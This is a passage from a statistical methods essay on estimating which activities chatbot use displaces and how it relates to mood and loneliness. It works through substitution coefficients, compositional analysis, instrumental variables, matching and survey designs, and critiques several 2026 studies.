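A day has 1,440 minutes. If researchers assign every minute to exactly one activity, ten more minutes with a chatbot mean ten fewer minutes of everything else combined. Suppose the student's days look like this on average:

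| Activity | Usual day | Day with ten more chatbot minutes | Change per extra chatbot minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 20 | 30 | |
| Web search | 40 | 36 | −0.4 |
| Television | 120 | 117 | −0.3 |
| Socialising | 90 | 88 | −0.2 |
| Sleep | 480 | 479 | −0.1 |
| Everything else | 690 | 690 | 0 |
| Total | 1,440 | 1,440 | −1 |

The last column contains *substitution coefficients*, the estimated change in minutes of another activity for each extra minute of chatbot use. They add up to −1 because a day has 1,440 minutes, so each extra minute with the chatbot leaves one less for all other activities combined.

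Greenacre and Erb (2026), in *The statistical analysis of complete compositional data*, prove that if researchers regress the time spent in each activity on the same predictors, the predicted times add up to 24 hours. In a UK survey of 980 people and 14 activities, they found that the oldest group had three more hours of leisure a day than people aged 18 to 29, so the oldest group must have spent three fewer hours on all the other activities combined.

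The arithmetic therefore guarantees that the coefficients add up to −1, so the evidence about chatbots is in how the loss divides among activities. Individual coefficients can fall outside the range from −1 to 0. When the cook spent 20 minutes with a chatbot instead of 50 minutes searching, and spent the 30 minutes she saved with her friend, the coefficients were −2.5 for searching and +1.5 for socialising, which also add up to −1.

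### When the coefficients do not add up

If the television was on during three of the student's ten extra chatbot minutes and researchers count both activities in full, television stays at 120 minutes, its coefficient is 0 instead of −0.3, and the coefficients sum to −0.7. Her recorded day adds up to 1,443 minutes. As before, the solution is to count "television with a chatbot" as a separate activity. It gains three minutes, chatbot use alone gains seven, and television alone loses three.

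Joining a log to a reconstructed day can cause a larger error. If the reconstruction has no chatbot category, the activities a student reports already fill all 1,440 minutes. Researchers who regress the minutes of each activity on logged chatbot minutes will then get coefficients that add up to 0, however much students used the chatbot. They first have to subtract the logged minutes from the episodes in which they occurred, keeping any overlap between chatbot use and another activity as its own category.

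The sum also falls short when researchers study only some activities. In an earlier version of his paper on internet use, Wallsten found that each minute of online leisure was associated with 0.27 fewer minutes of other leisure. His source, the American Time Use Survey, assigns each minute to one main activity, so the other 0.73 minutes must have come from activities other than leisure, although Wallsten took the shortfall as a sign that people did some online leisure alongside other things. Some of those minutes came from sleep. Business Insider's *Here's How The Internet Is Stealing The Time You Would Be Spending* cites a figure from the later version of 0.12 minutes less sleep per online minute.

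### Comparing a person's own days

The within-person regression compares each day with the same person's average:

minutes of an activity that day = person's average for that activity + b × (chatbot minutes that day − person's average chatbot minutes) + adjustments + error

The substitution coefficient is b, and the adjustments account for factors such as weekends and holidays. The student averages 90 minutes of socialising and 20 minutes with a chatbot. If b is −0.2, the equation predicts 90 − 0.2 × 10 = 88 minutes of socialising on a day with 30 chatbot minutes, 10 more than average. Researchers fit a separate equation for each activity, using the same days and adjustments.

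Researchers can also compare people's averages. The coefficients from this comparison also add up to −1, but they may divide the lost time among activities quite differently. If people who live alone use chatbots more and see friends less, the between-person coefficient for socialising will be large and negative, even if nobody's social life changes from day to day.

Small coefficients take a lot of data to detect. Suppose one person's socialising varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 60 minutes, and their chatbot use with one of 10 minutes. If days are independent and the records are exact, the standard error of the coefficient is about

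60 ÷ (10 × √number of days).

A study would then need about 7,000 days of data, such as two weeks from each of 500 people, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a coefficient of −0.2. If chatbot use varied by 30 minutes instead, about 800 days would be enough, which is another reason to recruit heavy users.

Chatbot use can also affect the next day's activities. If the student stays up with a chatbot on Tuesday and recovers some sleep by going to bed early on Wednesday, the same-day coefficient for sleep overstates what she lost. Researchers can account for this by adding the previous day's chatbot minutes to each equation. The coefficients for those minutes add up to 0 across activities because yesterday's chatbot use takes no time from today, so they measure only how it rearranges today's activities.

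### Choosing a swap

*Isotemporal substitution* estimates how an outcome differs when one activity takes the place of another for the same length of time. Mekary and Ding (2019), in *Isotemporal Substitution as the Gold Standard Model for Physical Activity Epidemiology*, date the method to 2009, when their team developed it because earlier research had ignored the fixed length of the day. Researchers include the total time and every activity except one:

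tiredness next morning = b₀ + b₁ × chatbot + b₂ × search + b₃ × socialising + b₄ × sleep + b₅ × everything else + b₆ × total time

This equation leaves out television, so b₁ is the expected difference in tiredness when a minute with a chatbot replaces a minute of television. If the equation left out sleep instead, b₁ would be the expected difference when a minute with a chatbot replaces a minute of sleep. If the records cover the full 24 hours, the total is always the same, so researchers can drop it from the equation.

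The method rearranges an ordinary regression and adds no information. In *Differential Associations of Occupational and Total Physical Activity with Sleep Quality*, a study of adults in the United Arab Emirates, the ordinary and rearranged regressions explained the same 4.6 per cent of the variation in sleep quality. The swaps are also hypothetical. *Are Reallocations between Sedentary Behaviour and Physical Activity Associated with Better Sleep* describes them as statistical modelling, not real changes in behaviour.

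Isotemporal substitution therefore can't reveal which activities chatbots replace, because the researcher chooses the swap. It becomes useful once researchers have the substitution coefficients. In the student's case, ten more chatbot minutes replace four minutes of search, three of television, two of socialising and one of sleep. To get the expected change in tiredness, researchers multiply each activity's minutes by the effect of swapping one minute of it for chatbot use, then add the results. Losing the one minute of sleep could affect tiredness more than losing the four minutes of search.

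### Minutes or ratios

*Compositional analysis* describes a day by the ratios between activities. Le, Dumuid and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Multilevel Compositional Data Analysis with the R Package multilevelcoda*, give formulas for people observed on many days. With D activities, one measure of chatbot use is

z = √((D − 1) ÷ D) × ln(chatbot minutes ÷ geometric mean of the other activities).

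The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product, and ln is the natural logarithm. Similar ratios describe the rest of the day, giving D − 1 measures. Researchers split each measure into the person's average and that day's difference from it, then use these parts as predictors or outcomes in a regression. They can convert the results back into minutes.

Ratios are good for testing whether chatbots take more than a proportional share from some activities. If every other activity shrank by the same percentage, the ratios between them would not change. The student's ten minutes follow a very different pattern:

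| Activity | Minutes lost in the example | Minutes lost if all shrank in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 4 | 0.3 |
| Television | 3 | 0.8 |
| Socialising | 2 | 0.6 |
| Sleep | 1 | 3.4 |
| Everything else | 0 | 4.9 |

But logarithms treat an increase from one chatbot minute to two like an increase from 60 to 120, although the second takes 60 times as much time from the rest of the day. They also can't be used for days without chatbot use, because zero has no logarithm. Leaving those days out would discard what is often the best available evidence of how people would spend their time without the chatbot.

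Researchers often replace zeros with a small number, but the number they choose can change the result. Suppose the student watches eight minutes less television on a day with 20 chatbot minutes than on a day with none. If researchers replace the zero with one minute, the estimated drop in television time is 2.7 minutes per unit of ln(chatbot minutes). The estimate falls to 2.2 if they use half a minute and to 1.1 if they use one second.

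In *Zero problems with compositional data of physical behaviors*, Rasmussen, Palarea-Albaladejo and colleagues (2020) tested three ways of replacing zeros in simulations based on movement data from 1,310 Danish adults. The best method predicted each missing value from the person's other activities. The two simpler methods inserted a fixed value and distorted the data more, especially when over 10 per cent of people had zeros. Replacing zeros with half a minute made people with no recorded running appear to run more than some people who had run. With the same replacement, someone who used a chatbot for 11 seconds would appear to use it less than someone who never opened it.

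These methods also assume that a zero stands for a small amount that the device missed, but a day with no recorded chatbot use usually had none. *Patterns of health behaviour associated with active travel* calls the first kind of zero "rounded" and the second "essential", and describes essential zeros as an unsolved problem for compositional analysis.

Le and colleagues argue that ordinary regression isn't valid for raw minutes, because the minutes spent on each activity equal 1,440 minus the minutes spent on all the others. Greenacre and Erb reply that researchers can leave one activity out and calculate its coefficient afterwards. They add that the original case for ratios concerned studies that cover only some parts of a whole, where the percentages depend on which parts are included. Because a full day always has 24 hours, they recommend analysing full days in minutes.

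The choice between minutes and ratios can affect the estimates. Greenacre and Erb used both methods to predict self-rated health, on a scale from 1 to 4, for 652 people under 60. Sleeping an hour less and working an hour more was associated with health 0.065 points better in the minutes model and 0.034 points better in the ratio model. The ratio model fitted these data slightly better, even though almost half the entries in the full survey were zeros, which the researchers had to replace with five minutes. Minutes still seem the better choice for studying displacement, because the question is about minutes and zeros don't have to be replaced.

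### A deadline and a chatbot

Working instead of sleeping probably doesn't improve anyone's health. Healthy people may simply work more. Substitution coefficients for chatbots have the same weakness, even when researchers compare a person only with herself. Suppose the student has an essay due:

| Minutes | Ordinary day | Deadline day | Same deadline day without a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 10 | 40 | 0 |
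| Studying | 120 | 150 | 200 |
| Friends | 90 | 30 | 20 |
| Total | 220 | 220 | 220 |

Researchers see only the first two days. On the deadline day, she used the chatbot for 30 more minutes and spent 60 fewer minutes with friends, so the coefficient for friends is −2. But without the chatbot, she would have studied longer that day and spent ten fewer minutes with friends, so the chatbot's actual effect was +0.25 minutes with friends for each minute she used it. The deadline reduced her time with friends, but the regression attributes the loss to the chatbot. The coefficients add up to −1 in both comparisons, so checking their sum can't reveal the mistake.

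Researchers can reduce this problem by asking each morning about deadlines and evening plans, then comparing days with similar answers. They should not adjust for how long a student ended up studying, because chatbot use affects study time. The morning questions will still miss some causes, such as a friend cancelling plans at six o'clock. The coefficients measure only minutes, so they can miss functional displacement, as when a cook asks the chatbot for recipes instead of her mother.

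### Households that took up ChatGPT

Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, tried to avoid this problem by using Comscore browsing records from home computers in more than 200,000 US households from 2021 to 2024. Their main analysis covers 42,886 households and compares 2024 with 2022, before most people had heard of ChatGPT. By the end of 2024, 16.3 per cent of households had used ChatGPT.

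A life event might change both a household's ChatGPT use and its browsing. Someone who loses a job, for example, may start using ChatGPT for cover letters and also spend more time on job sites. The researchers therefore used households' browsing in 2021, which predicted ChatGPT adoption but had nothing to do with recent events. An AI model listed five main activities for each website and judged which of them ChatGPT could do. A household's exposure was the share of its 2021 browsing time spent on sites where ChatGPT could do at least four of the five, such as Wikipedia or the study site Quizlet.

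Among households of similar age and income in the same area, those with 2.7 times the exposure were 1.9 percentage points more likely to adopt ChatGPT. Their leisure browsing also grew by about 2.9 per cent more. If ChatGPT caused all the extra growth, the effect of adoption is 0.029 ÷ 0.019, or about 1.5 on a logarithmic scale. This technique is called *instrumental variables*, and the full calculation gave these results:

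| Home computer browsing | Estimated effect of adoption | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Time on all sites | 3.5 times as much | 1.3 to 9.5 times |
| Time on leisure sites | 4.5 times as much | 1.1 to 18.5 times |
| Time on productive sites | No change | 0.4 to 2.8 times |
| Leisure share of browsing | +31 percentage points | +16 to +45 |
| Productive share of browsing | −21.5 percentage points | −37 to −6 |

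The intervals are calculated from the t-statistics that Blank and colleagues report. "Productive" browsing covers activities such as education, shopping and job search, and includes time on ChatGPT. The estimate of no change in productive browsing is very imprecise, since it could have fallen by more than half or more than doubled. The changes in each activity's share of browsing time are clearer. Search fell by 18 percentage points and news by 4, while games rose by 10.

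Blank and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT speeds up productive tasks and frees time for leisure. In support, they found that households spent 80 per cent of their browsing time on productive sites in the half-hour periods when they used ChatGPT, 25 percentage points more than similar households that never used it. Their estimates also show more leisure browsing and no change in productive browsing. Productive browsing normally grows when people spend longer online, so they argue that its failure to grow suggests tasks took less time. That could explain the lack of growth, but the extra time online must still have replaced some other activity, which the estimates don't identify.

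The data can't show what the added leisure browsing replaced, because they cover only online time on home computers. It could have replaced television, sleep or time with friends. It could also have replaced no other activity, if people just switched from watching videos on a phone to watching them on a laptop.

The size of the effect is another reason for caution. The same calculation implies that adopters spent about 3 per cent of their browsing time on ChatGPT, yet leisure's share rose by 31 percentage points. Exposure may be correlated with other changes in households. For example, a household that used homework sites heavily in 2021 may have included a student who graduated in 2023 and then had more free time. Blank and colleagues adjusted for the broad types of sites that households visited, and found no difference in browsing trends during the year before ChatGPT's release. These checks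 make this explanation less likely, but a graduation in 2023 would not affect the trends for 2022. The estimate also applies only to households that adopted ChatGPT because of their earlier browsing, and others may have responded differently.

### Searches that would have happened anyway

Over two years, ChatGPT adopters devoted a smaller share of their browsing to search. But in the half hour after a chatbot answers them, people search more. Iannelli (2026), in *Event-Time Confounding Under Bursty Human Dynamics*, gives the example of someone planning a trip who opens three hotel pages, asks a chatbot which neighbourhood is safest, then runs three Google searches. The chatbot's answer may have prompted the searches, or the person may have been about to make them anyway.

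Iannelli works for Scrunch AI, a company that sells AI-search services. The study used a commercial panel whose members had agreed to have their browsing, Google searches and chatbot use recorded. The main analysis uses US and UK data from July to September 2026 and includes only chatbot responses that came after at least five page views in the previous half hour and no other chatbot response in the previous hour. Only 4.5 per cent of responses qualified, mostly because people tend to ask several questions in a row.

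For each of these responses, Iannelli inserted timestamps at moments when the same person had not used a chatbot. Each moment was in the same month and six-hour part of the day as the response, and followed a similar amount of browsing that was speeding up or slowing down to a similar degree. No chatbot response occurred at these timestamps, so none could have caused the searches that followed. If searches were still unusually common afterwards, the activity already under way must explain it.

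People searched 4.4 times as much in the half hour after a real response as at ordinary moments, and 3.6 times as much after an inserted timestamp. The share of the increase that the timestamps reproduced is therefore

(3.6 − 1) ÷ (4.4 − 1) = 76 per cent,

with a 95 per cent interval from 64 to 88. Iannelli had registered this analysis before seeing the results. Comparing chatbot users with other people who had been similarly active over the previous 30 days hardly helped, as the timestamps reproduced 75 per cent of that increase too. A person's habits over a month reveal little about what they are doing at 9:12 on a particular evening.

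The apparent effect depends heavily on the comparison:

| Searches after a chatbot response, compared with | Apparent effect |
|---|---|
| Ordinary moments | 2.87 more searches an hour |
| Other moments after recent browsing | 1.05 more searches an hour |
| Moments with closely matching recent activity | 0.79 more searches an hour |
| The half hour before the response | About half as many searches |

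A before-and-after comparison would suggest that chatbots replace searches, while the other three comparisons suggest that they prompt more searches. The apparent fall in searches is also misleading, because people were already searching a lot when they turned to the chatbot. The drop at the inserted timestamps was about four-fifths as large.

Matching on recent activity removed most of the increase, but the remaining 0.79 searches an hour may not be an effect of the chatbot. The observed difference has two parts:

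observed difference = effect of the chatbot + difference that would have existed anyway

Matching reduces the second part only to the extent that the log records what the person was doing. In Iannelli's simulations, chatbots had no effect, but people tended to use them at moments that differed from other moments in ways the matching ignored, such as how recently the person had opened a page. When these differences were large, matching showed an increase in searches that the chatbot had not caused. Tests with a single set of inserted timestamps were too imprecise to detect the error. Differences as large as those in the real chatbot data caused little error, but this result applies only to differences that the log records.

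The log can't record intentions. A person may view the same eight pages on an evening when she is about to book a hotel as on one when she is only browsing. If she asks the chatbot only when she is about to book, the real responses will precede more searches than the inserted timestamps do, even if the answers have no effect on her searching. Iannelli shows that the logs can be identical whether or not chatbots cause searches. No test based on the logs alone could then distinguish the two cases, so researchers need random assignment or an assumption they can defend on other grounds.

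Displacement researchers can still use the test to find bad comparisons. Suppose the cook spends less time with friends in the two hours after opening a chatbot than at that time on an average evening. Researchers could insert timestamps on evenings when she had read recipe sites for just as long but never opened the chatbot. If she spent equally little time with friends after those timestamps, a long evening of cooking would explain the drop at least as well as the chatbot.

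## Relating chatbot time to mood and loneliness

If the cook feels low after using a chatbot, using it may have lowered her mood, or she may have opened it because she already felt low. Heavy users may also be happier or unhappier than other people for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. Researchers can separate some of these possibilities with a single regression on a usage log and repeated mood reports.

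### A model of mood from one prompt to the next

The standard model predicts a person's mood at each prompt:

mood now = b₀ + b₁ × average use + b₂ × (recent use − average use) + b₃ × previous mood + personal level + error

Recent use is the chatbot minutes logged just before the prompt, often in the preceding hour. Average use is that person's mean recent use across all their prompts. The coefficient b₁ is the between-person association, and b₂ measures how someone's mood differs when they have used a chatbot more than they usually do.

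Previous mood is how far the person's mood was above or below their own average at the last prompt, and b₃ is the share of that difference that lasts until the next prompt. The personal level allows for people who are more or less happy than others with the same average use. Researchers usually also adjust for the time and day.

The first two coefficients can have opposite signs. Suppose the cook and the student each answer two prompts, and previous mood plays no part:

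| | Chatbot minutes in the past hour | Mood (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Cook, first prompt | 0 | 52 |
| Cook, second prompt | 10 | 48 |
| Student, first prompt | 10 | 72 |
| Student, second prompt | 20 | 68 |

Each woman's mood is 4 points lower when she has used the chatbot ten minutes longer, so b₂ is −0.4 per minute. But the student averages 15 minutes and a mood of 70, while the cook averages 5 minutes and a mood of 50, so b₁ is +2 per minute. With b₀ at 40, the model gives the student's second rating exactly: 40 + 2 × 15 − 0.4 × 5 = 68.

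A regression that ignored who gave each rating would give a slope of 0.8 mood points per minute of chatbot use, which is wrong for both women. The student may be happier because she lives with friends, which has nothing to do with how a chatbot affects her mood. The within-person coefficient is a better estimate of that effect, but it still doesn't show whether the chatbot use or the mood came first.

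### Lonely before or lonely after

The term for previous mood deals with part of the problem. Suppose the cook's loneliness is usually 40 out of 100. At 2:00 it is 60, so at 4:30 she talks to a chatbot, and at 5:00 it is 48. That is 8 points above her usual level. But if half of any loneliness above her usual level normally lasts until the next prompt, her loneliness would have been 50 without the chatbot, which may have made her 2 points less lonely.

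Adjusting for earlier loneliness works only if the earlier survey prompt captured it. If a friend cancelled dinner at 4:15, the 2:00 rating would not reflect the resulting loneliness, and researchers would wrongly attribute it to chatbot use. Researchers can also reverse the model to test whether loneliness at one prompt predicts chatbot minutes in the next hour. A study may find both associations, because loneliness can lead to chatbot use, which can then change loneliness.

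The gap between measurements determines which changes a study can detect:

| Gap | What it can reveal | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Up to an hour or two | Relief or regret soon after a chat; loneliness that leads to a chat | Friendships that weaken over months |
| Morning to evening | Moods that last all day | Relief that fades within an hour |
| Several months | Slow changes in social life | Whether a lonely evening came before or after the chats |

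If a chatbot relieves the cook's loneliness for half an hour, her answer to a prompt three hours later probably won't show the effect. A week of prompts is also too short to show whether her friends gradually stop inviting her because she no longer calls, even if she answers every prompt.

Short and long studies can therefore reach opposite conclusions without either being wrong. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2026) found that, over a week, a companion chatbot consistently reduced loneliness just after use. The psychologist Elizabeth Dunn's own short studies have found that people feel good after talking to a chatbot, but she warns in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* that this doesn't make chatbots good for them in the long term.

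### The hour before a mood report

Researchers have combined usage logs with mood reports more often in studies of phones than of chatbots. In *Bidirectional associations between smartphone usage and momentary well-being in young adults*, Elmer, Fernández and colleagues (2025) studied three samples and compared each mood report with phone use in the hour before and the hour after it.

| Sample | People | Mood reports | Reports per person |
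|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 2022 | 225 | 7,874 | 35 |
| Netherlands, 2021 to 2022 | 17 | 2,566 | 151 |
| Netherlands, 2021 to 2022 | 13 | 1,533 | 118 |

When people had used their phones more than usual in the past hour, especially for social media, they felt slightly worse and lonelier. When they felt lonelier than usual, they used their phones slightly more in the next hour, again especially for social media. Social media use was more strongly associated with loneliness afterwards in people who were lonely in general.

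All these associations were weak, with standardised coefficients from 0.00 to 0.08. At the top of that range, phone use one standard deviation higher would go with loneliness 0.08 standard deviations higher, or 1.6 points for someone whose loneliness typically varied by 20 points on a 100-point scale. An earlier version of the paper, *The Feedback Loop Between Smartphone Usage and Momentary Well-Being*, gives separate ranges of 0.00 to 0.04 for mood and 0.04 to 0.09 for loneliness. Random error in the ratings shrinks such coefficients, so the real associations may be somewhat stronger.

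Haucke, Heinzel and Liu (2025), in *Objective risk and protective factors for momentary and daily loneliness*, found similar results among adults in Germany, recruited during the pandemic, who reported at least occasional loneliness and mild distress. They sent participants eight prompts a day for a week, and 189 of the 280 agreed to share records from their phones. As in the model above, the researchers separated each person's average app use from deviations from that average. For each standard deviation of social media use above a person's usual level in the past hour, loneliness was about half a point higher on a 100-point scale.

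Their survey asked how lonely people had felt "during the last hour", and the researchers added up app use over that same hour. Someone who felt lonely at 5:05 and opened Instagram at 5:50 would give the same answer at 6:00 as someone who opened Instagram at 5:05 and felt lonely at 5:50. A chatbot study should ask how lonely people feel at the moment of the prompt, so that the logged use comes first.

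Haucke and colleagues suggested that social media may replace social contact, based on an exploratory analysis of how the measures changed over time. Participants reported how long their last social contact lasted, which makes the study more relevant to displacement than if it had measured only mood. But many were living under lockdown, when they often couldn't see the people they would otherwise have seen.

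### From morning to evening

Schenkel, Nussbeck and colleagues, in *Digital generation*, used a longer gap. In 2015 and 2016, they asked 130 employees in German-speaking Switzerland about their mood every morning and evening for three weeks, and logged their app use in between. They left out the first week because of technical problems with the log, and weekends because app use might have different effects then. Participants used apps for an average of 29 minutes between the morning and evening diaries, including 11 minutes in chat apps.

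On days when people used their phones more than usual, their evening mood was no better or worse. Their morning mood also did not predict how much they used their phones. For chat apps, the estimates rule out a mood change much larger than 0.1 points on a five-point scale for every ten extra minutes of use.

That result is weak evidence about brief effects. On average, participants filled in the first diary at 6 a.m. and the second at 9 p.m., and an unusually good or bad morning mood did not clearly last until evening. If chatting at noon made someone feel worse for an hour, they would probably have recovered long before the second diary.

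Schenkel and colleagues did find two associations between people. Those who used chat apps more had less positive moods in the evening, and those with more positive morning moods used email less. They interpret the first as support for the theory that online contact displaces time with friends. But they did not measure time with friends, and the finding may be due to chance. Across their 14 models, they estimated 56 associations between mood and app use. If none were real, about three would still be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, and they found two.

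### One average for each person

A third way to combine the records is to calculate each person's average phone use. *Momentary Mood and Affiliation Following Social Interactions in the Digital Age* (2026) recruited 190 people aged 18 to 24 in Australia, the UK and the US. They sent screenshots of their phones' usage records, and 169 answered at least one of three daily prompts during the following week. A month after the first survey, 91 completed another.

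Participants spent an average of 6 hours and 23 minutes a day on their phones, including 2 hours and 32 minutes on social media and messaging. Social media and messaging time was associated with anxiety and depression, with standardised coefficients of 0.29 and 0.19 respectively, but total phone time was associated with neither. Over the month, only the association with anxiety remained statistically significant.

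These coefficients are larger than those in Elmer and colleagues' study, but they describe differences between people in symptoms over two weeks, so they don't conflict with the small within-person results. Each participant had only one figure for phone time, so the researchers could not test whether someone felt worse after an hour of heavier use.

The prompts asked about the most important social contact of the past two hours and how it had made the person feel. Happiness was 6.5 points lower on a 100-point scale after online contact than after meeting in person, and the feeling of being included was 5.5 points lower. People may save happier occasions for meeting in person, though, and asking how the contact made them feel encourages them to credit or blame it for their mood. The analysis also left out prompts where participants reported no contact, so it can't show whether online contact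 is better than none. That comparison is often more important for chatbots, since someone who talks to one late at night may have nobody else to talk to.

### Loneliness four months later

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, looked for slower changes in a 12-month survey of adults. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that the 2,149 participants lived in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia, and that 979 of them completed all four surveys, which were four months apart. Each survey asked how often they had used chatbots socially over the past four months, such as for conversation or advice on life decisions. In each survey, between 26 and 30 per cent had done so.

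The results depended on how the researchers measured loneliness:

| Measure | Did loneliness predict more chatbot use later? | Did chatbot use predict more loneliness later? |
|---|---|---|
| One question about emotional isolation | Yes | Yes |
| A broader measure of social connection | Yes | No significant association |

With either measure, lonelier people later turned to chatbots more. A single survey that finds more loneliness among chatbot users is therefore poor evidence that chatbots cause it, because the loneliness may have come first. The evidence that chatbot use predicts later loneliness is weaker, and Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

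Dunn's explanation for the difference is that social connection is part of a stable self-image, which a chatbot is unlikely to change within months, while feelings of isolation change more easily. That fits the results, but measurement error could also produce them. Suppose two people both rate their isolation as 4, although one is really more isolated. That person uses a chatbot more and four months later gives a rating of 5. Because the analysis treats the two as equally isolated at the start, the chatbot appears to have made that person more isolated. A single question is more prone to this error than a broader measure, and the association appeared only with the single question.

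Another survey suggests that results also depend on how chatbot use is measured. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students three times and asked how much support they felt they got from chatbots. Students who felt more supported at the second survey were less lonely at the third, by about 0.9 points on an eight-question scale for each standard deviation of support. But those who felt more supported also became more anxious about social situations, and that anxiety predicted more loneliness later. These findings don't contradict Folk and Dunn, because someone can use a chatbot often without feeling supported by it.

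### A year on Character.AI

None of these surveys tested whether chatbots affect loneliness by replacing time with people. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to test this in *Living with AI Companions*, a study of users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. They surveyed 1,182 US users and, about a year later, surveyed 439 of them again. They measured engagement in three ways: how intensively people used chatbots, how much they used them for companionship, and how much they confided in them.

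People who were more engaged at the follow-up spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the two associations to estimate how much of the link between engagement and well-being ran through time with people. For intensity of use, the calculation is

−0.17 × 0.14 = −0.02.

An increase of one standard deviation in chatbot engagement was associated with a decrease of 0.02 standard deviations in well-being through less time with people. The researchers conclude that less in-person contact mainly explains the link between chatbot use and well-being.

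Their figures don't support the word "mainly". After they adjusted for in-person time, the remaining association between intensity and well-being was −0.06, about three times as large as the part that ran through in-person time. The results for companionship and confiding were similar, at −0.05 and −0.02. The remaining associations were no longer statistically significant (p = 0.074 for intensity), but that doesn't show they are zero. On these estimates, less time with people accounts for under a third of the link.

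A more serious problem is when the researchers measured each part of the supposed chain:

| | First survey | Follow-up a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with chatbots | Yes | Yes |
| Time with people in person | No | Yes |
| Well-being | Yes | Yes |

The main displacement path runs from engagement to in-person time to well-being. Although the study lasted a year, all three were measured at the follow-up. The researchers adjusted for earlier well-being when predicting later well-being, but they could not adjust for in-person time at the start, so they can't tell whether anyone's in-person time fell.

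Suppose the student breaks up with her partner two months before the follow-up. She sees fewer people, feels worse and starts talking to a chatbot every evening. Her answers will fit the displacement account, even if the chatbot has replaced only television. The analysis adjusts for whether she was single at the first survey, but she was in a relationship then, so the adjustment doesn't account for the breakup.

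Comparing engagement at the first survey with well-being at the follow-up puts the two in the right time order, but their direct association was small and not statistically significant (−0.03 for intensity). Zhang and colleagues also found that people who were engaged at the start tended to stay engaged, and that continued engagement was associated with lower well-being. But this second association again relies on two answers from the same survey.

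They also checked whether the timing of the measurements mattered by simulating chatbot use at a point between the two surveys. Each simulated value was a weighted mixture of a person's first and second answers, plus random noise. The association with well-being stayed negative but became weaker as the first answer was given more weight, so the negative association doesn't depend on one exact mixture. However, the simulation adds no information about what people did between the surveys, and it can't show whether they lost company before or after they began to chat more.

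Some of the questions also make displacement hard to test. Only one of the seven intensity questions measures daily minutes, while others are about, for example, whether people feel proud of using chatbots or would be sorry to lose them. The measure of in-person time includes time with classmates and co-workers, so losing a job could reduce it as much as losing a friend. Three of the six well-being questions are about loneliness, belonging and support, so some association with time spent in company is almost inevitable.

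The findings are still consistent with displacement, and they come from people who use chatbots socially, among whom displacement may be most likely. A third survey that again asked about in-person time would let researchers test whether engagement at the first survey predicted a fall in that time by the second, and whether that fall predicted lower well-being by the third.

### What hourly records would add

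Zhang and colleagues recommend frequent mood reports or continuous logging for future research. Together, the two could distinguish evenings that look identical in a yearly survey. Here are two that the student might have:

| Time | Record | If the chatbot displaces company | If lack of company leads to the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5:00 | Prompt | With her flatmate, not lonely | Alone and lonely |
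| 6:00 to 6:40 | Log | Chatbot | Chatbot |
| 7:00 | Prompt | Alone in her room | Alone in her room |
| 9:00 | Prompt | Alone and lonely | Alone and lonely |

A survey about her typical week would record both evenings as 40 minutes of chatbot use, little company and loneliness. Her answer to the 5:00 prompt distinguishes them. One such evening proves little, because the flatmate may have gone out at 5:30, but researchers could compare many evenings that began with the same company and the same mood.

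A log also makes the mood reports far more useful, because it shows how long after a session each report was made. With six random prompts a day, a prompt arrives during the cook's daily ten-minute session on only about one day in 16. But a prompt arrives during the session or the hour after it, a 70-minute window, on about seven days in 16. Researchers can also compare her mood 10 minutes after a session with her mood 50 minutes after, to see how quickly any relief fades.

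A few weeks of experience-sampling prompts can't reveal changes that take a year. Researchers could collect app logs throughout the year and send prompts for two weeks every few months. The prompts would show how chats and moods follow each other within a day, and comparing the two-week periods would show whether the person spends more evenings alone than before.

No 2026 study appears to combine phone-wide logs with mood prompts throughout the day to study chatbots. Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Her*, came closest. They built their own companion service, with characters modelled on popular ones from Character.AI, and asked 102 people in Australia to chat on it every day for a week. All of them had used such services before. The platform recorded the conversations. Three times a day, after five minutes of chatting, it prompted participants to choose an emoji for their mood.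 Participants then spent a week without the service, and answered a depression questionnaire before the study and after each week.

People who began the study with problems such as depression, loneliness or social anxiety showed short-term relief while using the companions. Their moods also fluctuated more, and some people's depressive symptoms worsened after they stopped. Deng and colleagues conclude that the companions can bring relief while "masking longer-term deterioration".

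Other explanations fit equally well. People who score badly on a questionnaire often score better a week later whatever they do, because some of them happened to fill it in during a bad week. If participants' symptoms then worsened without the companion, it may have been helping them. And because the mood questions appeared only during chats, the researchers had no ratings from just before a chat or from the rest of the day for comparison.

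To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to prompt participants outside the chats and include a similar group that kept using AI companions during the second week. Random assignment would make the groups comparable. Zhao and colleagues used it in their study, which found that people who gave up general AI assistants became less lonely.

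## Taking chatbots away at random and tracking daily life

Random assignment is the most direct way to find out whether chatbots make people lonelier, but a comparison group may start using ChatGPT anyway, as the control households did with the internet. Zhao and colleagues instead ran a *deactivation experiment*, in which researchers randomly assign existing users of a service, in this case AI assistants, to give it up for a period. *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Dora Zhao, the lead author, wanted to study sustained use because many earlier experiments had looked at people just starting to use AI.

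### Two weeks or one day

The researchers screened 7,900 US ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. To qualify, people had to have used ChatGPT for at least a month, use it for at least 15 minutes a day, use Chrome as their main browser, and be willing to accept $40 a week to give up AI assistants. Of those screened, 2,895 would accept the money, and the researchers invited 1,250 who met the criteria. The final sample was 625 people, of whom 84.4 per cent used ChatGPT most often for productivity. Only 3.2 per cent of their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection.

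Between May and July 2026, one group gave up AI assistants for two weeks and the other gave them up for one day. The researchers balanced the groups by how heavily people used ChatGPT and how old their accounts were.

| | Two-week group | One-day group |
|---|---|---|
| Participants at the start | 306 | 319 |
| Bonus for abstaining | $80 | $5.71 |
| Completed the final survey | 263 (85.9%) | 237 (74.3%) |
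| Of those, abstained as agreed | 214 (81.4%) | 217 (91.6%) |
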